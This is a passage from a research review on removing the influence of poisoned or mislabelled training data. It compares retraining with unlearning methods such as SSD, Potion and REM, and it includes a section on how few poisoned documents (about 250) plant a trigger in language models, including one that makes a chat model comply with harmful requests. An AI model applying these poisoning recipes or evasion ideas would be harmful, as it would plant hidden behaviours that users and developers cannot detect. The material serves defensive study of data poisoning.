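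Mozafari and colleagues use a similar rule on their substitute set of triggered pictures, choosing the smallest correction to the weights that lowers the attack success rate on that set to 1% or less. The set should exclude pictures that really belong to the attacker's class, because a correctly repaired model would still assign them to that class, keeping the rate above 1%. The rule applies only to triggers, because random label errors have no attacker's class and therefore no attack success rate to measure.

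Schoepf and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the same settings for REM on all their tasks, datasets and networks. This suits a developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption her data has and so can't tune for it. REM still needs a stopping threshold for accuracy on the forget set, which they advise setting above the level of random guessing and below the model's normal accuracy. They report that the exact value matters little.

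All these rules measure how far the model has moved away from the wrong answer. A developer could sometimes do better by labelling a few of the found records herself. Anyone can label a picture of a dog, but a chest X-ray needs a radiologist. If she has found 50 poisoned images, she could keep ten out of the repair, label them by hand, and see how many the repaired model gets right. Ten images are too few to tell 84% from 89%, but would usually be enough to tell 84% from 20%, which is the difference between models B and A.

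## Does retraining without the identified records leave the harm in place?

If a developer removes the bad records she has found and trains a new model on the rest, the records she missed could cause the same harm. To test this, Goel and colleagues deliberately corrupted image collections, treated some of the corrupted records as found, and retrained on everything else.

### Three image collections and ten values of α

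Goel and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10, and the much larger WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100 and PCam, a set of lymph-node images. For the poisoning tests, they put the white-pixel trigger into 1% of the training images, or 500 of the 50,000 in each CIFAR set. For the mislabelling tests, they swapped half the labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Each class has 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 but only 500 in CIFAR-100, so the swap corrupted 5,000 images (10% of the data) in the first and 500 (1%) in the second. They tested ten values of α, the identified fraction, from 0.1 to 1.0.

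On the poisoned CIFAR sets, retraining did not improve corrected accuracy when α was below 0.8, and the result was still poor at 0.8. It beat every other method once α reached 1. Retraining also did poorly on the lymph-node images until the developer had found most of the poison. With swapped labels, corrected accuracy rose steadily with α.

On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model classified 90.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. The retrained models averaged 0.75 points higher, but at most values of α they still had the trigger. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed it.

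### What a hundred missed images can do

When the developer finds and removes 400 of 500 poisoned images, the other 100 make up about 0.2% of the remaining 49,600 training images. The model can still learn from them that white pixels in the corner mean class zero, because all 100 show that pattern and none of the clean images, which have no white pixels in that corner, contradict it.

Goel and colleagues also ran an experiment with only 100 images (0.2% of the data) poisoned from the start, and report trends consistent with the main results. If 100 images can plant the trigger in a model trained from scratch, 100 images left in the data can plant it again when the developer retrains from scratch. However, in the caption to these plots, they claim that methods do poorly with up to 80% of the poisoned images found only for the runs with 500 and 1,000 poisoned images. In the run with 100, finding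 80% leaves 20 images, which may be too few to teach the trigger.

Swapped labels behave differently because correctly labelled examples remain in the data alongside the wrong ones. Half the cats in CIFAR-10 keep the label "cat", so each mislabelled cat the developer removes raises the share that are labelled correctly. If she removes a fraction α of the mislabelled cats, (1 − α)/(2 − α) of the remaining cats are labelled "dog".

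| α | Poisoned images left, of 500 | Share of triggered pictures labelled class zero | Share of cats labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 100% | 9% |

The third column never changes, so the retrained model keeps the trigger until too few examples remain for it to learn from. The last column and the confusion between cats and dogs both fall with every step.

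### Why similar errors come back and scattered ones do not

Schoepf and colleagues explain the same contrast by regularity, which is how much the bad records have in common. They suggest measuring it with an existing statistic, the consistency score. Take a corrupted record x with wrong label y, and let f(x; n) be the answer of a model trained on n other corrupted records picked at random. The score is

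C(x, y) = the average, over n from 0 to |C|, of Pr[f(x; n) = y].

A high score means that the other corrupted records are enough to teach the model this record's wrong label. For a triggered image, the probability rises quickly with n. For an image with a random wrong label, it stays near chance however large n is, because the other errors don't help predict this one. Schoepf and colleagues rely on published scores for CIFAR-10, which match their ranking of trigger poisoning, class swaps and random errors.

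For retraining, the probability at n = |C| − |F| is more useful than the average. That is the number of corrupted records left in the data when a developer retrains, so the probability there roughly predicts how much of the harm will return.

Suppose there are 1,000 corrupted records and she finds 800. If the errors are random, the retrained model should classify about 91% of the 800 correctly, as it would any new pictures, because it has never seen them. It may memorise the other 200 wrong labels, so about 73% of the corrupted records end up with correct answers. If the 1,000 records are triggered images, the remaining 200 can teach the model the trigger again, and it will misclassify nearly all of the 800 she removed as well. Schoepf and colleagues report that retraining's performance at low α drops further and more suddenly when the corruption is more regular.

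The main test used 1,000 corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity. After retraining, the model gave 53.61% of the corrupted pictures their true labels, averaged over all three kinds of corruption and ten values of α. The original model already got 35.33% right, because a small network doesn't memorise every error. A clean model would get about 90%, so retraining closed roughly a third of the gap. Utility was 89.94% before retraining and 90.46% after. At full capacity the network memorised more errors, and retraining raised its accuracy on the corrupted pictures from 15.24% to 44.13%.

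These averages combine a type of corruption where retraining works in proportion to α with one where it mostly fails. They don't describe what any particular developer would get, but they show that retraining produces a model far from a clean one when the list is incomplete.

Another of their experiments helps to separate the number of missed records from their share. They corrupted 100 pictures in Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs with about 9,500 training images. This was about 1% of the data, the same share as in the main poisoning tests of Goel and colleagues, but only a fifth of the number. Methods that relearn missed corruption from the remaining data failed only at lower values of α, which Schoepf and colleagues attribute to the small number of corruptions. The pictures and the network's task also differed, so the result only suggests that the number matters more than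 the share.

### Counting poisoned documents in language models

Much better evidence on number and share comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch to see how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models usually train on more text, and the standard amount here was 20 tokens, or word fragments, per weight.

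Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random into the training text, then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. They treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

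With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the 250 documents' share of the tokens fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked equally well.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. The pattern appeared again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

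Training a model from scratch on clean text plus 250 poisoned documents is equivalent to retraining after an attacker has planted 500 and the developer has found and removed half of them. So although nobody in this study removed poison and retrained, the experiment shows that retraining would leave this trigger in place at α = 0.5. If the developer had found 400 and left 100, retraining would probably have removed the trigger.

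The fraction she needs to find follows from this. Let k be the largest number of missed documents that fails to plant the trigger. Retraining removes the trigger if |C| − |F| ≤ k, which is the same as

α ≥ 1 − k/|C|.

In these experiments k is between 100 and 250. The developer must therefore find 50% to 80% of the documents in a 500-document attack, and 95% to 98% in a 5,000-document attack. So no single value of α is safe, because a larger attack requires a more complete search.

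These numbers come from experiments with what Anthropic calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The values of k for text and images aren't comparable, since 100 images seem to be enough in CIFAR-10 and 100 documents were not enough here. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on purely clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German trigger, but a developer who has missed some of the poison can't be sure of having purely clean text.

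### Finding more of the poison, then retraining

The best defense of retraining is still that developers should search harder for the missing poison. How strong this defense is depends on what search tools can find.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a tool in *Δ-Influence*. It starts with one picture that the finished model gets wrong because of the poison, and traces the mistake back to the training images that caused it. The picture might be a misread stop sign that someone notices after the model is in use, or that a team finds while testing the model for weaknesses. The tool doesn't need a list of bad training records.

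The tool starts from influence functions, which score each training image by its contribution to the mistake. Many clean images also get high scores. Li and colleagues therefore look at how each score changes when they alter the picture. They blur, rotate or recolour it and pair it with a randomly chosen label, so that it no longer fits what the poison taught. For training image i and alteration j,

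ΔInfl(i, j) = influence of i on altered picture j − influence of i on the original picture.

In Li and colleagues' plots, the scores of poisoned images fell after every alteration, while those of clean images showed no clear trend. Because a single alteration still makes some clean images look poisoned, they repeat the calculation with many alterations and flag an image only if its score falls below a threshold in nearly all of them. They then retrain without the flagged images.

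The experiments used three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One added a black-and-white patch in the corner of the image, and another added a frequency trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image that people and software struggle to detect. The third, Witches' Brew, makes imperceptible changes to correctly labeled images so that the model misclassifies a picture the attacker has chosen. In the table, "found" is the share of poisoned images that the tool flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

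| Attack | CIFAR-10: found | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-100: found | CIFAR-100: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Corner patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

After retraining, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three cases for the next best detection methods. This evidence supports the reply, at least for small image collections and when the developer has a misclassified image to start from.

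The tool's low precision barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. To catch the 500 images with the frequency trigger, it flagged about 3,760, so retraining also dropped some 3,260 clean images, or 6.5% of the data. Methods that use the flagged images as a guide to what the model should forget lost much more accuracy, which is an argument for retraining when a search flags many clean images. Removing too many clean images can still hurt, though. On Imagenette with the corner patch, an ordinary influence score also found almost all the poison, but only 22% of what it flagged was poisoned, against 49% for Δ-Influence. The model retrained without the images it flagged was right on 68.7% of ordinary pictures, compared with 79.7% for Δ-Influence.

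The Witches' Brew result on CIFAR-10 is the most surprising, because retraining worked when the tool had found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%). Li and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the 403 poisoned images the tool had missed and leaving in the 97 it had found, and the attack succeeded every time. So retraining can work at α = 0.19 and fail at α = 0.81 on the same dataset, depending on which records the developer finds. In this attack, a few images cause nearly all the damage. For the frequency trigger, Li and colleagues conclude that the developer has to remove nearly every poisoned image, and they recommend this trigger to other researchers as a harder test than the corner patch.

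This also limits how well Goel and colleagues' results apply to real searches. They chose the identified records at random, as a random audit would, whereas a search that starts from the model's mistakes finds the most harmful records first.

The tool can fail when a developer starts from bad training images instead of a picture the model misread. When Li and colleagues started the trace from a known poisoned training image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the tool found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100 the same approach found 84% and worked. They say that starting from a training image also works for the patch and frequency triggers, where the pattern is the same in training and in use, but the developer may not know which kind of attack she faces. And since a trace explains only one mistake, it would probably miss a second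 attacker's trigger until someone saw that trigger work.

### When the retrained model is worse than the original

Some researchers still treat the retrained model as the ideal result when bad data is removed. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, expect a repaired model to approximate one retrained without the detected errors, and they compare five faster methods with it. In most of their experiments, they planted the errors and removed all of them, so no bad records were missed and the retrained model is also the clean reference. They used a ResNet-18 and judged every model by its accuracy on test images.

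Retraining usually did better. One test used CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed to those of similar-looking classes. Another used Food-101N, a collection of 310,000 food photographs, about 20% of which are mislabeled. The table also includes two tests with open-set noise, where CIFAR-100 pictures with arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels replaced some of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-100 pictures have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes.

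| Data | Original model | Retrained | An edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% labelled as a similar class | 89.4% | 93.3% | 92.8% (further training on the clean records) |
| Food-101N | 71.3% | 74.2% | 73.1% (random relabelling) |
| CIFAR-10, 30% replaced by foreign pictures | 95.1% | 93.8% | 95.0% (gradient ascent) |
| CIFAR-10, 30% wrong labels and 30% foreign pictures | 89.3% | 75.6% | 89.3% (SalUn) |

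Random relabelling gives each detected record a new random label and trains briefly. SalUn mainly changes the weights most involved in the detected records. On Food-101N, random relabelling came within 1.1 points of retraining and took 41 minutes instead of 422, though Santana and Cordeiro ran each method only once on that dataset.

Several methods beat the retrained model, but the margin means little where the retrained model itself is poor. In the last row, SalUn is almost 14 points better than retraining but no better than leaving the model alone. Gradient ascent in the third row changed the model less than any other method, and Santana and Cordeiro conclude that in this setting methods score better on the test by not unlearning. In a separate test, where the chance of a wrong label depended on the image, SalUn averaged 92.2% and retraining 91.8%. Retraining's runs varied by about 2.5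 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

They explain the open-set results by saying that the foreign pictures did little harm, since they contradicted nothing about the real classes, and that the network still learned something from them. Removing them left less data to train on. This failure differs from the one with missed poison because the developer found everything and retraining still made the model worse.

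Two of the figures call for some caution, however. The original model scored exactly 95.11% both with 30% of the pictures replaced and with 60%, although the second dataset has far fewer genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. The retrained model scored 91.0% with 60% foreign pictures but 75.6% with 30% foreign and 30% mislabelled, although removing all the bad records should leave about 20,000 correctly labelled pictures either way. Santana and Cordeiro don't explain this 15-point gap. Discarding data plausibly lowers accuracy, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much.

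They also tested three of the faster methods with partial lists of errors, on data with random wrong labels. Accuracy rose steadily as the share of detected errors given to each method went from 25% to 100%. One of these methods continues training on all the unflagged records, including missed errors, so it closely resembles retraining. Its steady improvement fits the regularity account, in which removing each random error helps by itself.

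### How many missed records a developer can afford

For scattered label errors, retraining is a sound repair at any α, provided the errors do enough harm to justify losing the data and training again. It corrects the model in proportion to the errors found, and the missed errors don't undo that correction. For a class swap, retraining is a partial repair that improves with every record found. For a trigger, it is nearly all or nothing, and the outcome depends on how many poisoned records remain, which can't be determined from α alone.

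A developer can get some evidence of how many bad records remain by auditing the remaining data. If she inspects m records at random and finds none that are bad, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/m of the remaining records are bad. To show that fewer than 100 poisoned images remain among 49,600, she would have to inspect about 1,500 and find none. That is a small job for pictures of cats and dogs, but for chest X-rays it might take three radiologists several weeks.

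The method doesn't scale to language models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens of data. If a typical document has about 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and showing that fewer than 100 of them are poisoned would mean reading about 7.8 million and finding none. An audit also can't find poison that the auditors don't recognise. Li and colleagues think the frequency trigger requires almost complete removal, but it is nearly invisible, so a clean audit by eye would give no assurance that the poison was gone.

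## Can a small identified sample be enough to repair a model?

A developer who has found 50 of 500 poisoned images gains almost nothing by retraining without those 50. If no other method did better, she could not make the model answer correctly on triggered pictures or match a model trained without any of the poison. The retrain reference would then be the only standard she could meet, even if it is flawed. The case for a different standard therefore depends partly on whether any method can repair a model using a small share of the bad data.

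### Shrinking the weights that hold a trigger

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that start from the existing model. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a 2023 method by Foster and colleagues, was the only one of the four that removed the white-pixel trigger from the CIFAR models when α was 0.1.

SSD first estimates how much each weight matters to a set of records. For each record, it works out how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, squares that number, and averages the squares over the set. Let I_F(w) be the importance of weight w to the found records and I_D(w) its importance to the whole training set. SSD leaves the weight alone unless

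I_F(w) > τ · I_D(w),

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. It multiplies each weight above the threshold by

β = min(λ · I_D(w) / I_F(w), 1),

where λ is a second setting. If λ is 1, a weight that matters 800 times as much to the found records as to the whole set shrinks to 1/800 of its value, which all but deletes it.

SSD does no further training, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from the missed images. Those images do count towards I_D, but they have little effect on the average because all 500 poisoned images make up only 1% of the training set. A weight that serves only the trigger will therefore have high importance on the found images and low importance on the full training set, whether the developer has found 50 of them or 400.

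This repair lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.94 points from 90.5%, so the model made almost twice as many errors on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 3.25 points. Triggered pictures appear only when an attacker sends them, but ordinary users would meet the extra errors every day, so a developer might reasonably decide against the repair. With swapped labels, SSD did not improve corrected accuracy, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

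Goel and colleagues suspected that a network stores a trigger in a few weights but spreads the confusion between two classes over many. To check, they plotted the ratio I_F / I_D for every weight. A few weights in the poisoned model had ratios around 800, while no ratio reached 200 in the model with swapped labels. This fits older defences that disable a trigger by pruning a small number of weights. On CIFAR-100, SSD worked only on the trigger even though the trigger and the swap each affected 500 images, so the amount of corruption doesn't explain the difference.

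### Potion: less damage, and repair from a single image

*Potion* traces SSD's damage to two causes. One is Goel and colleagues' method of choosing its settings, which *Potion* replaces with the stopping rule described earlier. The other is error in the importance estimates. SSD uses the ratio of two estimates, and if I_D happens to come out near zero, the ratio is enormous even for a weight that ordinary pictures need, and SSD wrongly shrinks it.

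To reduce these errors, they started from a later version of SSD that needs no labels. It measures how fast the size of the model's output changes as a weight changes. The output f(x) is a list of numbers, one for each class, and its length ‖f(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The importance of weight w is then

Ω(w) = the average over records x of |∂‖f(x)‖^p / ∂w|.

The earlier version sets p to 2, and Potion sets it to 1. The derivative of the squared length is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of the length, so squaring weights each picture in proportion to the length of its output. This weighting produces more extreme estimates, including the values near zero that cause errors in SSD.

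They tested these changes on the same trigger, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the ten usual values of α. The table gives averages. The middle column is accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of what a clean model achieves.

| Method | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without the found images | 40.7% | 0 |
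| SSD, settings chosen by search | 83.4% | 5.68 |
| SSD with the stopping rule | 87.5% | 3.76 |
| Stopping rule and squared output length | 92.5% | 2.62 |
| Potion (stopping rule and plain output length) | 93.7% | 1.41 |

Potion also took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining.

One test gave each method a single poisoned image. Potion brought accuracy on triggered pictures to 68% of a clean model's and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, while SSD and retraining changed almost nothing. The results had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Some of that variation may depend on which image the developer finds. If the image really belongs to class zero, the stopping rule would keep strengthening the repair until the model misclassified it.

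Other triggers and larger datasets were harder. The researchers tested these on a vision transformer, a different network design from the ones above, without changing Potion's settings.

| Trigger and data | No repair | Retrained | Potion | Clean accuracy lost by Potion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pixels, Imagenette | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 0.51 |
| Patch in a randomly chosen corner, Imagenette | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | 1.55 |
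| Faint wave over the whole image, Imagenette | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 2.13 |
| White pixels, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 0.36 |

Goel and colleagues' criterion is 90% of the clean model's accuracy. Averaged over α, Potion meets it for the white pixels on the smaller datasets and for the moving patch. It falls short for the wave and on ImageNet, though it beats retraining by a wide margin in both cases. The researchers suggest that a wave is harder to remove because it is mixed into the whole image, whereas a patch is a separate part of it.

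They did not test wrong labels on unaltered pictures, arguing that the model has to memorise each such record separately, so there is no common link to unlearn. Schoepf and colleagues later included that test among their thirty tasks. Potion badly damaged the model when the errors were random, which explains its low average accuracy on clean test pictures. Potion relies on the corruption sitting in a small set of weights, but random errors have no common pattern, so the network probably stores them in many different places. The stopping rule makes the damage worse, because Potion keeps shrinking weights until the model stops giving most of the found records their wrong labels, and by then it has shrunk weights the model needs for ordinary pictures.

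### Why SCRUB works when there are only two answers

SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the identified records and training it on all the others. *Potion* points out that the others include the poisoned records the developer missed, so each pass over them can teach the trigger again. On the poisoned CIFAR datasets, SCRUB did poorly unless the developer had found most of the bad images.

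On PCam, the lymph-node images, it did well with far fewer found records, as Goel and colleagues had expected. PCam has only two classes, so pushing the model away from the wrong answer pushes it towards the right one. In CIFAR-10, pushing the model away from class zero leaves nine other classes, and the found records don't show which is right. SSD also worked on PCam at small α. Retraining, continued training on the unflagged records, and Bad Teacher, which makes the model's answers on the found records random, all did poorly until the developer had found most of the poison.

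This explains which class the model picks after SCRUB, but not why SCRUB's passes over the unflagged images didn't bring the trigger back on PCam. Those images also included missed poison with wrong labels. If relearning fully explained SCRUB's failure on CIFAR, SCRUB should have failed on PCam too. Perhaps it weakened the trigger on CIFAR as well, but the triggered images ended up in other wrong classes. Attack success rates would help to settle this, but Goel and colleagues measured corrected accuracy, which doesn't distinguish images still assigned to the attacker's class from images assigned to another wrong class.

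The advantage is useful for yes-or-no diagnoses, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but it would not apply to the classifier that sorted heart scans into five diagnoses.

### REM: a temporary place for the corruption

SSD and Potion never train on the remaining data, so they avoid relearning the corruption but cannot repair the accuracy they lose. SCRUB does train on that data, which risks bringing back the trigger. Schoepf and colleagues designed a four-step method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), to recover the accuracy without keeping the corruption.

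REM first expands the network by adding channels to every convolutional layer. Each channel is a group of weights that detects some feature, and the new weights start at random values.

Next, REM removes the corruption from the original part of the network with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that best restored facts in Rezaei and colleagues' language-model tests. This step uses only the found records and stops when the model predicts the recorded labels for few of them. The missed records aren't used, so they can't reintroduce the corruption, but the model loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Schoepf and colleagues chose NPO over Potion here because Potion's damage on random errors was too severe to repair.

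In the third step, REM trains the enlarged network on the whole training set, including the corrupted records, to restore that accuracy. Every picture passes through all of the original part but only an assigned subset of the added part. The found records all share one subset, and every other picture gets a randomly chosen one. At the same time, REM keeps pushing the original part away from the found records' wrong labels. The network can then fit those labels most easily through the shared subset, so it learns the corruption there.

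Finally, REM discards the added part, and whatever it absorbed goes with it. The network that remains is the same size as the original.

REM's design borrows from Example-Tied Dropout, a 2023 training recipe by Maini and colleagues. It gives each training example some private neurons to store that example's peculiarities, and switches those neurons off once training ends. This helps with random errors but not with triggers, because the link between white pixels and class zero is a general rule, which the network learns in the shared neurons. REM gives the found records a shared subset of neurons, which is meant to catch such rules.

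Schoepf and colleagues checked that the corruption moved from the original part of the model to the added part, as intended. In a test that used a trigger, with half the poison found, the original part at first gave 99% of the corrupted pictures their wrong labels. After five passes through the data, this had dropped to about 10%, and the added part had taken over the corruption. The researchers describe 10% as random chance for ten classes. But a well-repaired model should also put about 10% of the pictures in class zero, the poison's target, because about a tenth of them really belong there, so this figure alone can't distinguish a repaired model from one that guesses.

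The healed scores can show whether a small identified sample is enough to repair a model. The figures below are averages over the thirty tasks (ten values of α at each of three levels of regularity), with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the half-size ResNet-9.

| Method | Corrupted pictures healed | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7% |
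| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7% |
| Retraining without the found records | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5% |
| Example-Tied Dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.1% |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4% |

A clean model would classify about 90% of these pictures correctly, so REM closed roughly 84% of the gap, compared with about a third for retraining. REM lost no clean accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues report no sudden breakdown at any combination of α and regularity. On a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, REM's lead was smaller because the network had memorised fewer of the scattered errors. REM scored 73.3%, retraining 56.4% and no repair 51.0%.

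Redirection added a few points at most to REM's score when Schoepf and colleagues tested the method's parts, although they call it essential. When they trained on the unflagged records without redirection, while still pushing the original part away from the found labels, the product was 69.8%. Full REM scored 73.4%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.4 points respectively. Most of the improvement over NPO alone came from restoring accuracy on the remaining data and suppressing the found labels at the same time. Redirection may matter more for triggers when α is low, because relearning is then the main danger, but an average over thirty tasks would not show this.

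### Resetting weights with the help of saved gradients

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, a 2026 method that doesn't need the bad records. At the end of training, the developer saves the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Since the total loss is a sum over records, subtracting the gradient for the records she keeps leaves the gradient for the ones she wants to remove.

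RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on those records. It then gives each weight a score, with ε as a small constant that prevents division by zero:

KV = (|g(D) − g(D \ F)| + ε) / (|g(D)| + ε),

where g(D) is the saved gradient and g(D \ F) is the gradient for the records she keeps. A low score means that the weight has little left to gain on the removed records, which the researchers take as a sign that it already fits them closely. RELOAD resets the lowest-scoring weights to random values and trains on the remaining data until the loss settles. This is nearly the reverse of SSD's rule, which picks the weights whose changes would affect the found records most.

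On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, the researchers report high corrected accuracy at every α from 0.1 upwards, while the other methods often struggled at low α. This is surprising because the last stage trains on data that still contains up to 90 poisoned images, and other methods that do this have relearned the trigger. One possible explanation is that the developer had information she usually lacks. The appendix describes experiments that copy Goel and colleagues' settings, except that she corrects the records that were found and puts them back into the training data. But the appendix describes correcting a triggered image as removing the pattern, which would add an ordinary picture and do nothing to contradict the 90 that remain. The main account of the result doesn't mention corrected records, so they may not have been used.

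The comparison also conflicts with earlier work on Bad Teacher. The researchers found that Bad Teacher beat RELOAD on poisoned CIFAR-100, though it used much more computation, while Goel and colleagues found that Bad Teacher did badly on both triggers and swaps. Until someone independently repeats the RELOAD tests, they are weaker evidence than Potion's results, which extend a shared benchmark and fit a known account of where networks store triggers.

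The researchers also tested RELOAD on language models, but the task was to make a model forget invented authors, so there were no corrupted facts to restore. RELOAD preserved the model's general abilities when it removed 1% of the authors, but not when it removed 5% or 10%. Rezaei and colleagues did test whether models recovered the correct facts, but they supplied all the false passages. So neither experiment shows whether a language model can recover from corruption when the developer has found only a tenth of the corrupted data.

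### How representative the sample has to be

Goel and colleagues drew the found records at random from the corrupted ones, and *Potion* follows their design. Random sampling may matter less when there is a single fixed trigger. Every poisoned image shows the whole pattern and the same wrong label, so a developer who had found only the most obvious ones would still have enough to repair the model. *Potion*'s results with one image support this.

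When the patch moved between corners, Potion restored almost all of the lost accuracy if at least a tenth of the poison had been found, but the researchers saw no unlearning with only one image. One reason may be that a single image shows the patch in only one of the four corners. Ten random images would show it in all four about 78% of the time, and 50 would almost always do so. Another may be that the trigger hardly affected the one image found. The trigger often didn't work, since the unrepaired model already reached 56% of a clean model's accuracy on these pictures.

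Repair would probably fail in a different way if the sample came from only one of two attacks. If a tip-off reveals the white squares but not the faint stripes, as in the earlier example, the weights that store the stripe would matter no more to the found images than to ordinary ones, so SSD and Potion would leave those weights unchanged. REM's shared channel would form around the square, and its third step would train on the striped images as well. These are predictions from how the methods work, and the experiments above don't test them because they used one kind of corruption at a time.

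When label errors are random, a developer can't use a sample of them, even a perfectly random one, to work out which other records are wrong. A method can correct the missed errors only by making the network give up memorised details in general. Example-Tied Dropout does this during training, and so does using a smaller network, which has less room to memorise. Schoepf and colleagues found that REM did better on irregular errors at low α when they applied it to a model already trained with Example-Tied Dropout, although the model's accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 90.5% to 88.1%. In this case, the way the network is trained contributes more than the identified records do.

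It is also unclear how large the sample must be. Apart from the single-image tests, the smallest samples above contained 10 poisoned images out of 100. Repair would be harder if the attacker knew the method. Dampening depends on a trigger occupying a few weights, so the attacker would try to design one that occupies many. The faint wave was not designed to defeat Potion, yet when only one poisoned image had been found, Potion raised accuracy on triggered pictures only from 14% to 24% of a clean model's accuracy.

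## Do good test results show that the bad data's influence is gone?

The best repairs bring a poisoned model's accuracy on pictures containing the trigger close to a clean model's. This shows that the repaired model handles the tested pictures, but the poisoned records may still affect it in ways the test doesn't detect. Conversely, a model can pass a privacy test and still respond to the trigger.

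### Passing a membership test with the trigger intact

Suppose a developer finds 400 of 500 poisoned images and retrains the model without them. The new model never trained on those 400, so no membership inference test, however strong, can show that it did. But Goel and colleagues found that models retrained this way often still respond to the trigger. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that a membership test on the found records is the wrong test when the aim is to remove a behaviour.

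Even the original, unrepaired model might pass the simple loss test, which compares the model's losses on the found records with its losses on pictures it never saw. A poisoned model confidently puts any white-cornered picture in class zero, whether or not it trained on that picture. If the comparison pictures also have white corners and the label "class zero", the losses will be low in both groups and the test will find little difference between them. Stronger tests might still detect one.

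Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a membership test on other examples of the same behaviour could expose the problem, since it might show that the model trained on them. But the developer would need those examples to run it, and she is looking for a test because she hasn't found them. If she knows what the trigger looks like, she can learn more by adding it to a few hundred new pictures and counting the wrong answers.

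A behaviour test can also miss remaining influence if it checks only for the exact wording of the listed data. Triantafillou and colleagues describe language models that no longer produced the exact text they had been trained to forget, but still produced paraphrases of it. The unlearning methods had moved probability away from that wording, and some of it went to other wordings with the same meaning.

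### Noise that leaves a trace but causes no errors

Pawelczyk and colleagues created the reverse situation, in which a model behaves well but is still influenced by deleted records. They added random noise to 750 training pictures from CIFAR-10 (1.5% of the data), kept the correct labels, and saved a copy of the noise. The noise has no pattern that could mislead the model, so accuracy on test pictures hardly changes. But training on the noisy pictures makes the model's weights depend slightly on the noise in each one.

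To detect this, they compute one number for each noisy picture. Let x be the picture before they added the noise, and let ξ be the noise, a list of 3,072 random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss at x with respect to the picture, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The statistic is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

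where ⟨g, ξ⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. It measures how far the noise points in the direction that raises the loss.

If the model never trained on the noise, g and ξ are independent. The sum ⟨g, ξ⟩ then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖, so I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This holds for any model, so the auditor doesn't have to train hundreds of extra models for comparison. If the model did train on the noisy picture, its loss should be lower in the direction of the noise, so I should be negative on average.

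For one ResNet-18 network, the average of I was 0.013 with fresh noise and −0.346 with the noise used in training. Pawelczyk and colleagues then applied an unlearning method to all 750 noisy pictures. The average moved only to −0.234, so about two thirds of the trace remained.

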